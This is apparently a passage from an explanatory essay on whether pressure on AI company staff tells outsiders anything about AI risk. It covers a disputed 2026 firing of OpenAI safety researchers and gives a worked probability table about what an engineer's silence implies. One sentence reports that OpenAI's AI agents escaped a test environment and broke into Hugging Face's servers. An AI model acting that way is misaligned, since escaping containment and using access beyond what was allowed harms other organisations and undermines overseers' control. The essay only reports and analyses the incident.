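Evidence of pressure on staff is more specific than most accusations of motive, because witnesses and documents can confirm the events. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although Alexander says this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Pressure can also affect people whose concerns are unrelated to extinction. Schneier and Sanders say that Google dismissed Timnit Gebru, a leader of its AI ethics team, for pointing out the risks of ever-larger language models. Google said that she had resigned.

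The most prominent recent case followed OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's own investigation, and Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR.

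CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes OpenAI's public statement that an investigation had found the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

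The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him in person, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He considered that communication his job. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni say in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the company had given Wang this access for recruiting and that its IT staff had failed to remove it when she asked. They say she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

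Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says that senior people at OpenAI knew of this work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety before its short-term interests. The three also deny leaking information for a news article about OpenAI's Astra model, and say the article damaged their work.

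Without the company's evidence, outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both could be partly true if OpenAI found real violations but would have overlooked them in employees who caused it less trouble. Showing this would require comparing how the company treated similar violations by staff who didn't work on safety, as Oostrom compared trials of the same drugs.

Even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals, they could discourage other employees from speaking, because employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure which conversations are safe. Korbak and colleagues say that people they worked with at OpenAI have become afraid to speak. But the three are in a dispute with their former employer, so they aren't neutral witnesses, and nobody has published a survey of the remaining staff. Before the dismissals, 394 OpenAI employees had signed the *Pacing the Frontier*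 petition, so many were willing to express concern publicly at that time.

### What silence can and can't show

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a new AI system has a dangerous fault. An engineer who would know about the fault, and who never raises false alarms, says nothing. The more likely the engineer would be to report a real fault, the more the silence should reassure the listener.

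| Pressure on the engineer | Chance of reporting a real fault | Probability of a fault after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | About 2% |
| Strong | 20% | About 8% |
| Complete | 0% | 10% |

Pressure makes silence less reassuring, but it can't raise the listener's probability that the system is dangerous above the initial 10%. Pressure alone is therefore no reason to think the system is dangerous.

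The same is true of surveys. Suppose 40% of a company's staff privately put the risk of extinction at 10% or more, but half of them answer below 10% because they fear their managers will see their answers, so the survey reports 20%. Someone who learns this should raise their estimate of that share from 20% to 40%. They may also give more weight to the idea that the risk is high, because a larger number of informed people believe it. But the pressure on staff doesn't show whether the worried 40% or the other 60% are right.

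Pressure could still increase the danger by affecting how the company works. Korbak and colleagues argue that a catastrophe becomes more likely if researchers can't raise problems internally or work closely with outside evaluators. This is plausible, but it is a claim about preventing accidents, and the evidence for it would be unreported faults or tests that outside evaluators couldn't run.
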